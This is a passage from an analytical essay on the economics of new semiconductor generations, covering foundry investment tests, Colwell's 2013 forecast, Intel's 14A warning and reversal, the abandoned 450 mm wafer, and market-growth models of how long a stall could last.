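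| Money spent two years earlier | $16,000 |

The two rows for halved sales differ because a foundry that expects fewer orders can build a smaller fab. In the planned case, research still costs $10 billion, but capacity costs $25 billion instead of $50 billion. Low sales therefore do the most damage when the foundry doesn't expect them. If progress stalls because the market is too small, research and design costs will matter more than the headline price of the fab, because a company can't halve them by planning for half the sales.

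Forecasting volume is hard. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Customers have to predict their needs over much of that period. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said he believed each customer's demand figures, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies can each sincerely expect to win the same market. TSMC therefore makes its own estimates and checks how far along its customers' data centers are, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

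A long useful life helps almost as much as high volume, and generations now last well beyond the five years in the example. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that 7 nm chips still brought in 10% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, eight years after their introduction, and 5 nm chips brought in 28%. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a generation once it reached its target, but it is now building more 3 nm fabs, which will open in 2027 and 2028, and converting some 5 nm tools to 3 nm production. Reusing tools lowers the true cost of the generation they were first bought for.

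But a node's long life also raises P_old, because a foundry that can sell 3 nm wafers profitably into the 2030s gives up more by moving those customers to a newer node.

### The customer's side of the test

A foundry can charge at most what its customers gain from moving to the new generation, and those customers have their own design costs to recover. An extra $300 million for a new design adds $1,000 to each wafer for a company that needs 300,000 of them, but $30,000 for one that needs only 10,000.

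Small customers therefore stay on older processes, so the foundry sells fewer wafers of the new generation and has to recover more of the research cost from each one. The consultancy McKinsey, in *Moore's law: Repeal or renewal?*, estimated that the move from 32 to 22 nm raised chip design costs by up to 50%, process development costs by about 45% and fabrication costs by about 40%. It expected fewer kinds of product to use the leading edge, but thought the remaining ones, such as mobile devices, would grow fast enough to support it.

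McKinsey also considered what would happen if new generations kept improving performance but stopped lowering costs. Buyers who needed performance would keep paying for them, while memory chips would become a commodity. McKinsey thought the industry was heading that way but did not expect the situation to last. It predicted that rising capital spending would reduce leading-edge companies' return on investment.

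TSMC's results don't fit that last prediction. Its return on equity, the yearly profit as a share of what its shareholders own, was about 46% in the second quarter of 2026. McKinsey used a slightly different measure, and we can't infer much about weaker rivals from one dominant company's results. Still, the most expensive generations so far have been very profitable for the company that makes most of them.

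Customers now get modest gains for their money. TSMC promises that, compared with N2 chips, A14 chips will run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and hold close to 20% more transistors in the same area. Whether these gains justify a new design depends largely on how much the customer values the power saving.

### Old profits and rivals

An established foundry and a newcomer can reach opposite decisions about the same generation. In the worked case, a newcomer with no existing business needs a margin of $13,200 on each wafer, while the established foundry needs $21,200 because it would be replacing its own sales. This effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, gives a successful company a reason to delay the next generation.

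A competitor can remove that reason. P_old in the test is the profit the company would earn in the future if it kept its current generation, and that profit may be small if a competitor is about to offer something better.

Suppose two foundries each sell 1.2 million wafers of the old generation a year, at a margin of $8,000 a wafer. If only one builds the new generation, its margin rises to $24,000, while the other has to cut its prices and its margin falls to $3,000. If both build, competition holds each company's margin to $18,000. Volumes stay the same in every case, and building has a fixed cost of $60 billion per company. The table shows the present value of one company's profit over five years, minus the fixed cost if it builds.

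| | The other company stays | The other company builds |
|---|---|---|
| This company builds | $49.2 billion | $21.9 billion |
| This company stays | $36.4 billion | $13.6 billion |

Each company does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build, and each ends up $14.5 billion poorer than if both had stayed with the current generation, though their customers get better chips. A forecaster who added up the industry's costs and profits would conclude that the new generation doesn't pay, but would be wrong to expect that nobody will build it.

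Economists disagree about how strongly an established company responds to such threats. Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that it has more to lose than a challenger has to gain. If a sole supplier earns $100 million, but two competing suppliers would earn only $40 million each, the challenger would pay up to $40 million for a new technology, and the sole supplier would pay up to $60 million to keep it from the challenger. Their model assumed that whoever spends enough is certain to get the invention. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied that when success is uncertain and the winner takes most of the market, the established company invests less than the challenger. It is in less of a hurry because it keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds.

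Chip manufacturing fits neither model neatly. Development is uncertain, as Reinganum assumed, but a new generation takes the old one's market only gradually, and owning a 2 nm process doesn't stop other companies from developing their own. When asked whether TSMC considers competitors' plans when it expands, Wei answered that "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition". In October he added that the company did not want to leave business opportunities to others. Chief executives routinely say such things to investors, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the schedules. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, and Intel has committed to its competing 14A for the same year, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*.

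If only one leading-edge manufacturer were left, it would no longer have to build the next generation just to keep its customers. But it would receive the whole industry's orders, and the industry would pay for research only once, so the next generation would be more likely to pay for itself. Concentration could therefore bring a stall closer or delay it, depending on whether the loss of competition outweighs the added volume.

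### Colwell's chain of doubts

In August 2013 Robert Colwell, a former chief architect of Intel's processors who headed DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office, told a conference of chip designers that new chip generations would soon fail this test. In his slides, *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law* (Colwell, 2013), he noted that processor clocks had become 3,500 times faster between 1980 and 2010, and that better chip architecture had added perhaps another factor of 50. He expected much weaker gains from the generations down to 7 nm, and asked whether companies could keep selling new chips that were only 10% better than the last.

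A chipmaker spends billions on a new generation of chips because it expects to earn many more billions later. Colwell told CNET, in comments that Scientific American republished, that a company as large as Intel might not invest if it came to doubt those profits. He argued that this decision alone could end Moore's law, because the companies that make the production tools would then stop investing too.

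Chipmakers face a coordination problem because each depends on the others to buy enough machines to cover the toolmaker's development costs. Suppose a toolmaker must spend $6 billion to develop a new machine and earns $50 million on each one it sells. If three chipmakers each want 50 machines, it earns $7.5 billion and goes ahead. If one of them drops out, the toolmaker expects only $5 billion and cancels the project. The other two then can't build the next generation of chips, even though it would have been profitable for both.

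Colwell had noticed that doubts about one generation of chips can also discourage investment in the generation before it. He explained in The Register's *Silicon daddy* (2013) that Intel made relatively little from its flagship processors. It sold three million Pentium Pros at about $1,000 each over a year and a half, and the total of roughly $3 billion was not much by Intel's standards. The large profits came later, when smaller and cheaper teams adapted the same design to the next manufacturing processes. A company would therefore find a 7 nm flagship less attractive to design if it could not expect to sell a shrunken version at 5 nm.

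Suppose a 7 nm design would lose $2 billion by itself but make possible a 5 nm version that earns $6 billion after its own costs. The company builds both. If it learns that the 5 nm version won't be profitable, it cancels the 7 nm one too. The last generation anyone builds may then come earlier than its own costs and sales would suggest.

The two remaining chipmakers could cover the toolmaker's missing $1 billion by paying $10 million more for each of the 100 machines they buy between them. They might not need to if the third company's customers still want new chips, because those customers will take their orders to the other two, which will then want 150 machines between them. Colwell's chain therefore holds only if the third company drops out because customers in general won't pay, rather than because of its own troubles.

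Companies also coordinate in advance. TSMC says it plans capacity with toolmakers well ahead, in good times and bad. Customers can also put up money. Some of Intel's were considering buying shares in the company or prepaying for chips, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*.

### The forecast and what happened

For planning at the Defense Department, Colwell assumed that 7 nm would be the last generation and would arrive in 2020. He personally expected the industry to struggle on to 5 nm even if it offered little advantage, which would move the earliest end date to 2022. Computerworld quoted him as saying "I pick 2020 as the earliest", though he allowed that somebody might talk him into 2022.

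Part of his scenario came true when Intel, the company he had used as his example, fell years behind its own schedule. acmqueue's *Chipping Away at Moore's Law* (2020) remarked that Intel had not shrunk its transistors since 2014. This slightly overstated the delay, because Intel had started selling some 10 nm laptop chips in 2019.

The rest of the industry continued without it. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 5 nm chips brought in 28% of its wafer revenue, 3 nm chips 33% and 2 nm chips 8%. So 69% came from generations later than the one Colwell had treated as the last for planning purposes, and 41% from generations later than 5 nm.

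This episode tests his argument about toolmakers only partially. The event he feared didn't happen, because Intel had technical trouble and never decided that shrinking was unprofitable. Still, the episode shows that toolmakers can find enough business elsewhere while a very large chipmaker struggles for years. It is stronger evidence against his forecast dates of 2020 to 2022. Manufacturers have brought out two further generations since 5 nm and customers have paid for both, so the forecast was wrong even if the industry hasn't come as far as the names of the generations suggest.

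Colwell was largely right that the gains would shrink. A14's expected speed gain is close to the 10% he worried about. But he underestimated what some customers would pay for gains of that size.

### Common errors

Forecasters often compare the price of a fab with a year's revenue. Around 2003, the physicist Hoi-Kwong Lo projected in *Why Quantum Information Processing* that a fab might cost $40 billion by 2010, about 10% of the chip market's yearly sales, and gave this as an economic reason why Moore's law would end. The projection was far too high, but even a $40 billion fab would cost about $10.6 billion a year if the price were spread over five years at 10% interest, or 2.6% of a $400 billion market. Whether that is too much depends on the extra profit the fab brings in. Using today's revenue makes the comparison even more misleading, because the fab will earn its money in a future market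 that may be larger or smaller.

Optimists make the opposite mistake when they count all the revenue from a new generation as a gain. Many customers now buying 2 nm wafers would otherwise have bought 3 nm ones.

A falling profit margin can also mislead, because a new generation can lower the margin while gross profit grows. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 because 2 nm shipments rose. The company had warned that the new generation would take 3 to 4 percentage points off the margin in the second half of the year. The margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%, but revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, so gross profit grew from about $27 billion to $31 billion. Whether a generation pays depends on the dollars it earns over its whole life, and its first year is usually the worst.

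Ongoing fab construction is weaker evidence than it seems that the next generation will be profitable. Suppose the foundry in the worked case has already spent $40 billion of its $60 billion when it learns that each wafer will earn only $8,000 more than the old ones. Those extra earnings are worth $36 billion today, so the foundry would not have started if it had known. But finishing costs only another $20 billion, so it finishes. Because lead times are five to seven years, companies could keep opening new fabs for some time after the next generation stopped looking profitable.

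When a company leaves the leading edge, the next generation can become more profitable for those who stay, even though observers tend to treat the exit as evidence about the whole industry. Suppose three companies equally share a market of 1.2 million wafers a year, and each must spend $20 billion whatever its share. Each needs an extra margin of about $13,200 per wafer. If one leaves and its customers split evenly between the other two, each remaining company needs only about $8,800.

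## Steps the chip industry dropped, delayed or rescued

According to premise 3 of the plateau argument, nobody takes a step that has stopped paying. Chipmakers have faced steps that might not pay several times since 2000, and have reacted differently. Some companies left the leading edge permanently. The industry gave up on larger wafers but paid extra to finish EUV lithography. Intel warned in 2025 that it might drop its next generation, then committed to it a year later.

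### From twenty manufacturers to three

About 20 companies made chips at 130 nm, the leading edge of the early 2000s. About ten years later, only five made chips at 22/20 nm, according to a 2012 count by Benini reproduced in *Slowing Moore's Law*. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Intel counted three companies investing in 2 nm: TSMC, Samsung and itself. It left out Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, which made its first trial 2 nm transistors in 2025.

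Companies that left the leading edge often kept designing advanced chips. Building a fab in Germany had hurt AMD's finances, and in 2009 it spun off its factories as the foundry GlobalFoundries, with money from Abu Dhabi. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. Both companies then bought their chips from foundries, so the industry kept their orders even though it had fewer manufacturers.

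The number of manufacturers can fall a long way before a new generation of chips becomes unprofitable for all of them. Suppose a generation brings in $60 billion of extra profit, before fixed costs, and each manufacturer must spend the same fixed amount to take part. At $3 billion each, the market can support 20 manufacturers. At $12 billion it can support five, and at $20 billion three. A single company could still make a profit at $50 billion, and the generation would become unprofitable for everyone only if the fixed cost passed $60 billion.

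In this simple model, the number of manufacturers depends on the ratio of profit to fixed cost. That ratio must have dropped steeply between 130 nm and 22/20 nm. Since 2018 the same three companies have kept competing to make the most advanced chips, which suggests that profits have roughly kept up with costs. But this is a generous reading, because Intel's foundry business has been losing billions of dollars and governments have helped pay for new plants.

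### GlobalFoundries stops at 7 nm

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries suspended work on its 7 nm process indefinitely. In 2017 Sanjay Jha, then its chief executive, had estimated that a fab for 7 nm chips would cost $10 to $12 billion, and one for 5 nm $14 to $18 billion. GlobalFoundries would have spent less on 7 nm because it planned to use its existing plant in New York State. But the first stage of that plant had already cost more than $4.6 billion, about $1 billion of it reportedly from the state, and the company would have had to pay for 5 nm within a few years.

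Jha's successor, Tom Caulfield, attributed the decision to customers, few of whom were ready to move to 7 nm. He said designing for a new generation had become so expensive that most of them wanted to get more out of the existing ones. GlobalFoundries would therefore spend its research money on specialised versions of older processes, such as those for radio chips.

AMD, GlobalFoundries' most important customer for advanced chips, announced on the same day that TSMC would make its 7 nm products. TSMC had started 7 nm volume production that spring, and AMD's 7 nm processors reached buyers in 2019. GlobalFoundries has not reversed its decision. More than seven years later, Intel still listed it with UMC and SMIC as a foundry that concentrates on mature processes.

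Caulfield may well have been right about his own company, because a foundry with few customers for 7 nm could not have spread the cost over enough wafers. TSMC could, and it was still selling 7 nm wafers in 2026. Anyone judging 7 nm by GlobalFoundries' prospects would have wrongly concluded that it was unprofitable.

### Larger wafers and the 2012 ASML deal

The chip industry had planned to move from 300 mm wafers to 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. If a machine for the larger wafer costs 1.5 times as much and takes the same time per wafer, the cost of processing a given area falls by a third (1.5 / 2.25 = 0.67).

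Larger wafers save much less on lithography than on other steps, because the machine prints a wafer one small field at a time and needs more than twice as long for a wafer with 2.25 times the area. Suppose lithography's cost per area stays the same while every other step becomes a third cheaper. If lithography makes up 20% of processing costs, the total falls by 27%. If it makes up 40%, the total falls by only 20%. The industry therefore stood to gain less from larger wafers as lithography's share of costs grew.

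In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a pilot line for 450 mm wafers by 2012, and in 2011 they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a development programme in Albany, New York. Much of the cost would fall on the toolmakers, who had to redesign almost every machine in a fab. If they succeeded, chipmakers would need fewer machines for the same amount of silicon. The toolmakers had also waited a long time to recover their spending on the previous change, to 300 mm, and were reluctant to go first again.

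ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography, was trying to finish EUV at the same time. EUV machines print with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm in earlier machines, and can draw in one pass a pattern that otherwise takes several. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. In 2012 the light was still so weak that test machines printed fewer than ten wafers an hour, while a fab needed about 100.

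That summer ASML asked its biggest customers to share the cost. Intel bought 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for a total of about €3.85 billion. ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders rather than spending it on engineering. But the three chipmakers also promised €1.38 billion for research over five years. That came to €276 million a year, a little under half of ASML's research spending at the time.

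Intel promised €829 million of the research money, and intended twice as much of it for 450 mm machines (€553 million) as for EUV (€276 million). ASML suspended its 450 mm work in late 2013 because it could not tell when, or whether, its customers would want the machines. The Albany programme wound down a few years later, and no chipmaker has moved production to 450 mm wafers since.

Chipmakers began using EUV to produce processors in volume in 2018 and 2019, six or seven years after the deal. Until then, they kept shrinking their circuits by printing the finest layers in several passes with older machines. All three leading-edge manufacturers now use EUV.

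With this deal, chipmakers solved the coordination problem with toolmakers that Colwell raised a year later. But nobody knows whether ASML needed the money. It was profitable and had been working on EUV for years, so it might have finished anyway, perhaps later.

The two projects also offered different rewards. Every leading-edge manufacturer needed EUV to avoid adding more and more printing passes. Only the largest could fill a 450 mm fab, so smaller manufacturers had reason to fear the change, and the toolmakers expected to sell fewer machines. A step that saves the industry money overall can therefore fail because the companies that must pay for it don't gain from it.

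### Intel's warning over 14A

In 2025 Intel said it might stop developing more advanced processes, as GlobalFoundries had done. It was bringing its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm, into production and developing the next one, 14A. On 24 July it filed its quarterly report, Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2025), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a passage quoted in CRN's *Intel*, the company wrote that if it failed to win a significant outside customer and meet important customer milestones for 14A, it faced the prospect that "it will not be economical to develop and manufacture Intel 14A" or the generations after it. It might then pause or drop them, along with various fab projects.

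Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive since March 2025, explained to investors that Intel could earn a reasonable return on its manufacturing processes up to and including 18A by making only its own products. He said 14A would require so much capital that Intel would also need a meaningful outside customer. "I will only invest when I’m confident those returns exist," he said, as quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025). In September the finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said Intel would build 14A capacity only if outside customers committed to enough orders, according to Techzine's *2026 will be a pivotal year for Intel’s Foundry* (2025).

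Intel repeated the warning in its annual report in January 2026, writing that it "may pause or discontinue" 14A and its successors. It explained that processes that use EUV need "manufacturing volumes beyond what we expect from our own products" to be economical. The cost of developing such processes and building the fabs had grown faster than Intel's products business, and Intel had not yet won a significant outside customer for any of its processes.

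Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence by itself. But Intel also acted on this one by slowing construction of its new fab in Ohio and cancelling a fab in Germany and an assembly plant in Poland. It had already taken a $755 million charge in 2024 for penalties it expected to owe the investors in its Irish fab for delaying construction there.

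Stopping would have been expensive too. Intel had more than $100 billion of property, plant and equipment, most of it for manufacturing, and expected to write off a significant part if it stopped. That money was already spent, but Intel also risked having to repay government grants and make further payments to the investors who had helped finance its fabs in Arizona and Ireland. It would come to depend on outside foundries for its most advanced products, particularly TSMC, with which it had no long-term contract.

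By announcing its doubts about 14A, Intel may also have made 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, harder to sell. Customers spend years and a lot of money designing for a foundry's process, and they might stay away if they believed no further generation would follow. Colwell had seen the same effect in processor design. Lower sales of 18A-P would leave Intel less money to develop later generations.

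Intel thought that a decision to stop developing 14A and later processes "may be effectively irreversible", because competing at the leading edge takes decades of continuous investment, experienced engineers and up-to-date plants. It still expected to make most of its products itself until at least 2030, on processes up to 18A-P, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel might cancel 14A process node development and the following nodes*. TSMC and Samsung would have continued, so the lasting halt would have been limited to Intel.

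A month after the first warning, the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already allocated to the company, according to CRN's *5 Things Intel’s CFO Said About US Equity Deal, CPU Road Map*. Zinsner said that $5.7 billion had arrived and that Intel no longer needed to raise money elsewhere in the near term. The deal brought Intel less new money than the $8.9 billion figure suggests, because Intel was already due to receive the grants and now had to give up shares for them. The deal also brought no orders for 14A. Five months later, Intel still described its chances of finding a large customer for 14A as uncertain in its annual report.

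### Intel's reversal

Intel's position then improved quickly, mainly because AI data centers needed more of its server processors. In its April *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intel said it expected outside customers to make their first design commitments for 14A between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by June the company had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity.

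On 23 July, about a year after the warning, Tan announced that Intel had decided to "fully commit to high volume ramps in 2028", with trial production of its own 14A chips to begin in the second half of 2027. In *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), he gave two reasons: encouraging progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products. He also said that 14A had fewer defects and better transistors than 18A did at the same stage. Intel raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion and forecast significantly more for 2027.

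Tan did not name an outside customer for 14A. Outside customers provided $293 million, or about 5%, of the foundry business's $5.8 billion in revenue that quarter, and the business made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. Shilov attributed the commitment to demand for Intel's own processors. Revenue from Intel's data center business was 59% higher than a year earlier. So Intel seems to have gone ahead before meeting the condition it set in 2025, because its own sales now covered more of the cost than it had expected.

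Tools and fabs had not become cheaper over those twelve months. Better yields helped, but the sales forecast changed most. Intel's 2025 judgement that 14A might not be economical was probably sincere, and reasonable given the orders Intel could see, but it predicted the following year poorly.

In an earlier case, Intel halted work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after completing about $1 billion of construction on a project expected to cost more than $10 billion, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. After a pause of about three years, Intel announced in 2017 that it would finish the plant, and opened it in 2020.

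Signs of outside demand for 14A increased in the autumn of 2026. Zinsner told investors that customers had moved from evaluating the process to asking how much capacity they could get (van Gerven, 2026, *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process*). In November Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. The unnamed company will use 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Neither that contract nor an earlier one with the Japanese chip designer Socionext is for 14A. Stan noted that Socionext had announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new deal differed.

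On 1 December, Intel's CFO, Zinsner, told a conference that some foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel, though the company did not name them, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). Three days later, Shilov reported that customers were also considering prepayments to secure future capacity. Intel said, "We do not need to raise money".

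A prepayment would be better evidence than a share purchase that Intel's 14A process will be profitable, because 14A lacked orders more than cash. A customer that pays $5 billion two years early gives Intel a benefit worth about $870 million at a 10% discount rate, and it has a strong reason to go through with its order. Buying $5 billion of shares would also provide cash, but the buyer may not have ordered anything.

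In July 2025 Intel was looking for a customer to make its 14A process worthwhile. By December 2026 customers were considering paying in advance for a place in the queue. Volume production was still two years away, though, and Intel had missed its schedules before.

### TSMC waits for High-NA EUV

Chipmakers can also delay an expensive tool without delaying the next generation of chips. High-NA EUV machines have larger optics than standard EUV machines and can print details about 40% smaller, but they cost around $380 million each, roughly twice as much.

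TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the technology would be mature by then and its cost suitable for volume production, as 张 reported. When an analyst asked whether adopting it later than competitors put TSMC at a disadvantage, he said it did not. Lack of money cannot be the reason for waiting, because TSMC was spending $60 to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, and 20 of the machines would have cost about an eighth of that.

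An invented example shows why a company might delay buying a machine that works and that it can afford. Suppose a standard machine costs $200 million, a High-NA machine costs $380 million, and either can make a million passes a year for five years. Each pass then costs $40 on the standard machine and $76 on the High-NA one. A fine layer needs one pass on the High-NA machine but two on the standard machine, with $20 of extra etching and cleaning between them.

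| Way of printing the layer | Cost per wafer |
|---|---|
| Two passes on a standard EUV machine | $100 |
| One High-NA pass at full speed | $76 |
| One High-NA pass at 70% of full speed | $109 |

The new machine pays off only if it runs at at least 76% of its full speed. A chipmaker that expects frequent breakdowns in the early machines can do better by printing twice while other companies find the faults.

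A High-NA machine covers only half the area of a standard one in each exposure, so it has to print the largest AI chips in two halves that fit together exactly. Larger masks would solve this, and TSMC plans to introduce them in 2031.

Intel (2026), by contrast, announced with its July results that it was already using High-NA machines in high-volume production of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. A company trying to catch up has more to gain from early experience with a new tool. Intel also lists High-NA machines among the causes of the steep rise in the capital a leading-edge fab needs, so adopting them early probably added to the costs that made it doubt 14A.

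TSMC's decision has not delayed its published schedule. The company plans volume production of A14 in 2028, using the second generation of the transistor design it introduced at 2 nm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). A13 and A12 are to follow in 2029, 张 reported in July. All three are due before TSMC begins to use High-NA machines. A13 and A12 come only a year after A14, so they are probably refinements of it or of each other rather than two more full generations.

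TSMC's Wei said in October that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to become the larger of the two. These claims come from the company selling the process, but it has begun to prepare capacity for A14.

### Companies, technologies and the industry

One company's exit is weak evidence about whether the next generation will be profitable for the industry as a whole. GlobalFoundries had too few customers for 7 nm, and in 2025 Intel expected to have too few for 14A, but in both cases TSMC had enough to build the competing generation. An exit can also strengthen the remaining companies, as happened when AMD moved to TSMC. A company that exits tends to stay out, because its engineers leave and its customers redesign their chips for another foundry, whereas a pause in construction is much easier to undo.

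The abandoned 450 mm wafer is better evidence for the plateau argument. The largest chipmakers wanted it and paid for development, and physics did not rule it out. It has gone unused for 13 years because the companies could not agree that it was worth the cost. So a growing, profitable industry can leave a possible improvement unused for a long time. But larger wafers were only one way to make transistors cheaper, and chipmakers continued with the others. A plateau would require all of the important ways to fail at about the same time.

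So far, at least one manufacturer has taken on every new generation of chips. Whenever a company dropped out, a competitor was ready to take its orders. That was likely when there were 20 manufacturers, or even five, but is less assured now that there are three, one of which seriously considered leaving in 2025. A single company's decision can now affect the whole industry.

The rescues were also far smaller than the $60 billion fixed cost of a generation in the earlier worked example. Chipmakers put €1.38 billion into ASML's research, and the US government put $8.9 billion into Intel. Customers, governments and rival manufacturers have each paid to keep a project or a company going. But TSMC has not yet announced that a generation would be unprofitable to build, so nobody knows whether these groups would pay for one that even TSMC had turned down.

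## Judging whether a stall would last

Suppose TSMC one day decides against building the next generation of chips, and no competitor, customer or government steps in. Progress in chip manufacturing would stall, but a stall of three years would hardly affect a forecast for 2060. According to premise 4, the stall would last for decades. That claim needs its own argument, because whatever made the next generation unprofitable can change while the industry waits.

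A stall becomes an economic plateau in computing only if all of these conditions hold the whole time:

1. The value of the next step does not catch up with its cost, because the market stops growing or because the step offers buyers less and less.
2. The fixed cost of the step does not fall while the industry waits.
3. No government or other strategic buyer pays for the step for reasons other than profit.
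4. Nobody finds another route to more computing per dollar.

The more conditions a stall depends on, the less likely it is to last. If each condition had a 3% chance of failing in any given year, each would have a 54% chance of holding for 20 years, but all four would have only a 9% chance of holding that long. If the yearly chance of failure were 1%, all four would have a 45% chance. The yearly chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. But a slump in chip sales would also shrink the research budgets that might have made the step cheaper, so a long stall is somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests.

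### Waiting for the market to catch up

Let F be the fixed cost of the next generation, and V the value today of the extra profit it would bring, as in the investment test. Suppose that V grows with the chip market at a rate g while F stays the same. The stall ends after t years, when V × e^(gt) = F, so

t = ln(F / V) / g.

The foundry in the earlier case had to spend $60 billion and needed $13,200 of extra margin per wafer. If its customers will pay only $6,600 extra, V is $30 billion, half the cost. The foundry then has to wait 23 years if the market grows at 3% a year, or 7 years if it grows at 10%.

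| Cost divided by value | Wait at 3% growth | Wait at 7% growth | Wait at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 23 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 4 | 46 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 77 years | 33 years | 23 years |

A chip generation that costs ten times its value in a fast-growing market can take as long to become worth building as one that costs twice its value in a slow-growing market. Predicting a plateau therefore requires an estimate of how fast the market will grow, as well as the price of the next fab.

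The growth rate in the formula must be the market's growth relative to the fixed cost of the step. If engineers' pay and machine prices rise by 3% a year and push up the fixed cost at the same rate, a market that grows by 3% never becomes large enough to cover it. If the fixed cost instead falls by 3% a year, thanks to better tools or design methods, the 23-year wait shortens to 12 years.

A manufacturer with no rivals might wait even longer, because a step that barely breaks even today will be worth more later. It does best to build when the step's value V reaches F × r / (r − g), where F is the fixed cost, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of V. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, that threshold is 1.43 times the fixed cost, which V reaches about 12 years after the break-even point. A $60 billion generation would then be worth about $26 billion more than it cost,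 or about $8 billion when discounted to today. A company with a rival can't wait this long, so a stall could last longer if only one company remained at the leading edge.

### Why rising costs alone produce a slowdown

The same reasoning applies to a whole series of generations. Suppose each costs c times as much as the one before. After the industry has built one, the market must grow by a factor of c before the next one pays, so the interval between generations settles at

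ln(c) / g.

Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so it rises by a factor of about 1.41 between generations two years apart. If each new generation has to wait for the market to grow by the same factor, generations would be about five years apart with market growth of 7% a year and 11 years apart with growth of 3%. Keeping them two years apart would take growth of about 17%.

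Bajarin's estimates of the cost of capacity at 5 nm and 2 nm, which are two generations apart, give a lower c of about 1.35. At TSMC's current pace of roughly one generation every three years, that would fit growth of about 10% a year. This is a loose check, because his figures leave out research and chip design.

In this model the interval between generations is long but constant. If each generation doubles the number of transistors and arrives every five years, chips hold 64 times as many after 30 years. With a two-year interval they would hold about 33,000 times as many. This is a slowdown rather than a halt, even though the cost of each generation keeps rising. Most writers who predicted an economic end to Moore's law argued only that costs outgrow the market, which by itself leads to longer intervals.

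It takes a further assumption to turn the slowdown into a plateau:

- **The market stops growing.** As g approaches zero, the interval becomes endless.
- **Costs rise faster with each step.** If successive generations cost 1.41, 2, 2.8 and 4 times as much as the one before, the intervals at 7% growth are 5, 10, 15 and 20 years.
- **The gains shrink.** TSMC promises almost 20% more transistors per area with A14. If every later gain were a fifth smaller than the last (16%, then 12.8%, and so on), chips would never hold more than about 2.6 times as many transistors per area as at 2 nm, however many generations followed.
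- **The market grows only because chips improve.** If growth is 7% while chips get better but drops to 2% in a stall, the wait for a step that costs twice its value goes from 10 years to 35.

Shrinking gains are the most worrying of these because they have already begun. Chipmakers used to double density with each generation and now achieve less. Smaller gains also reduce what customers will pay for a new generation, so they lengthen the time between generations as well as lowering the level that hardware can eventually reach.

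### How fast the market is growing

The chip market is growing in 2026, which is the opposite of what a plateau requires. *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (Tsai, 2026) puts sales in 2025 at $791.7 billion. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry's statistics body, expects sales of $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

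Most of the forecast jump in semiconductor revenue comes from memory. WSTS expects memory revenue to rise by 344.8% in 2026, to $1.02 trillion, and logic revenue by 55%, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Without memory, the market would grow by about 38%. That is still extraordinary, but memory prices multiplied because of a shortage, so they are weak evidence of what customers will pay for a finer logic process.

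Forecasters also disagree about the near future. In August the research firm Gartner expected sales of $1.9 trillion in 2027, $700 billion less than WSTS expected in December. Nobody can reliably estimate the formula's g for the next 20 years when forecasts for the following year differ this much.

In the long run, the size of the world economy limits the growth of chip sales. Chip sales in 2026 are about 1.5% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion, already above the 1% that Moore thought they would hardly exceed. They can outgrow the economy for a while longer, but g must eventually fall to a few per cent a year. A gap that opened then would take decades to close, whereas one that opened during the current boom would close within a few years.

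That moment could come sooner if AI spending levelled off. Gartner expects AI data centers to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030, according to Prokerala's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026). If revenue from AI data centers then stayed flat while all other chip sales grew by 5% a year, the whole market would grow by about 2.4% a year. At that rate, the market would take about 30 years to grow enough to justify a chip generation that cost twice its value.

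### Lost skills and closed suppliers

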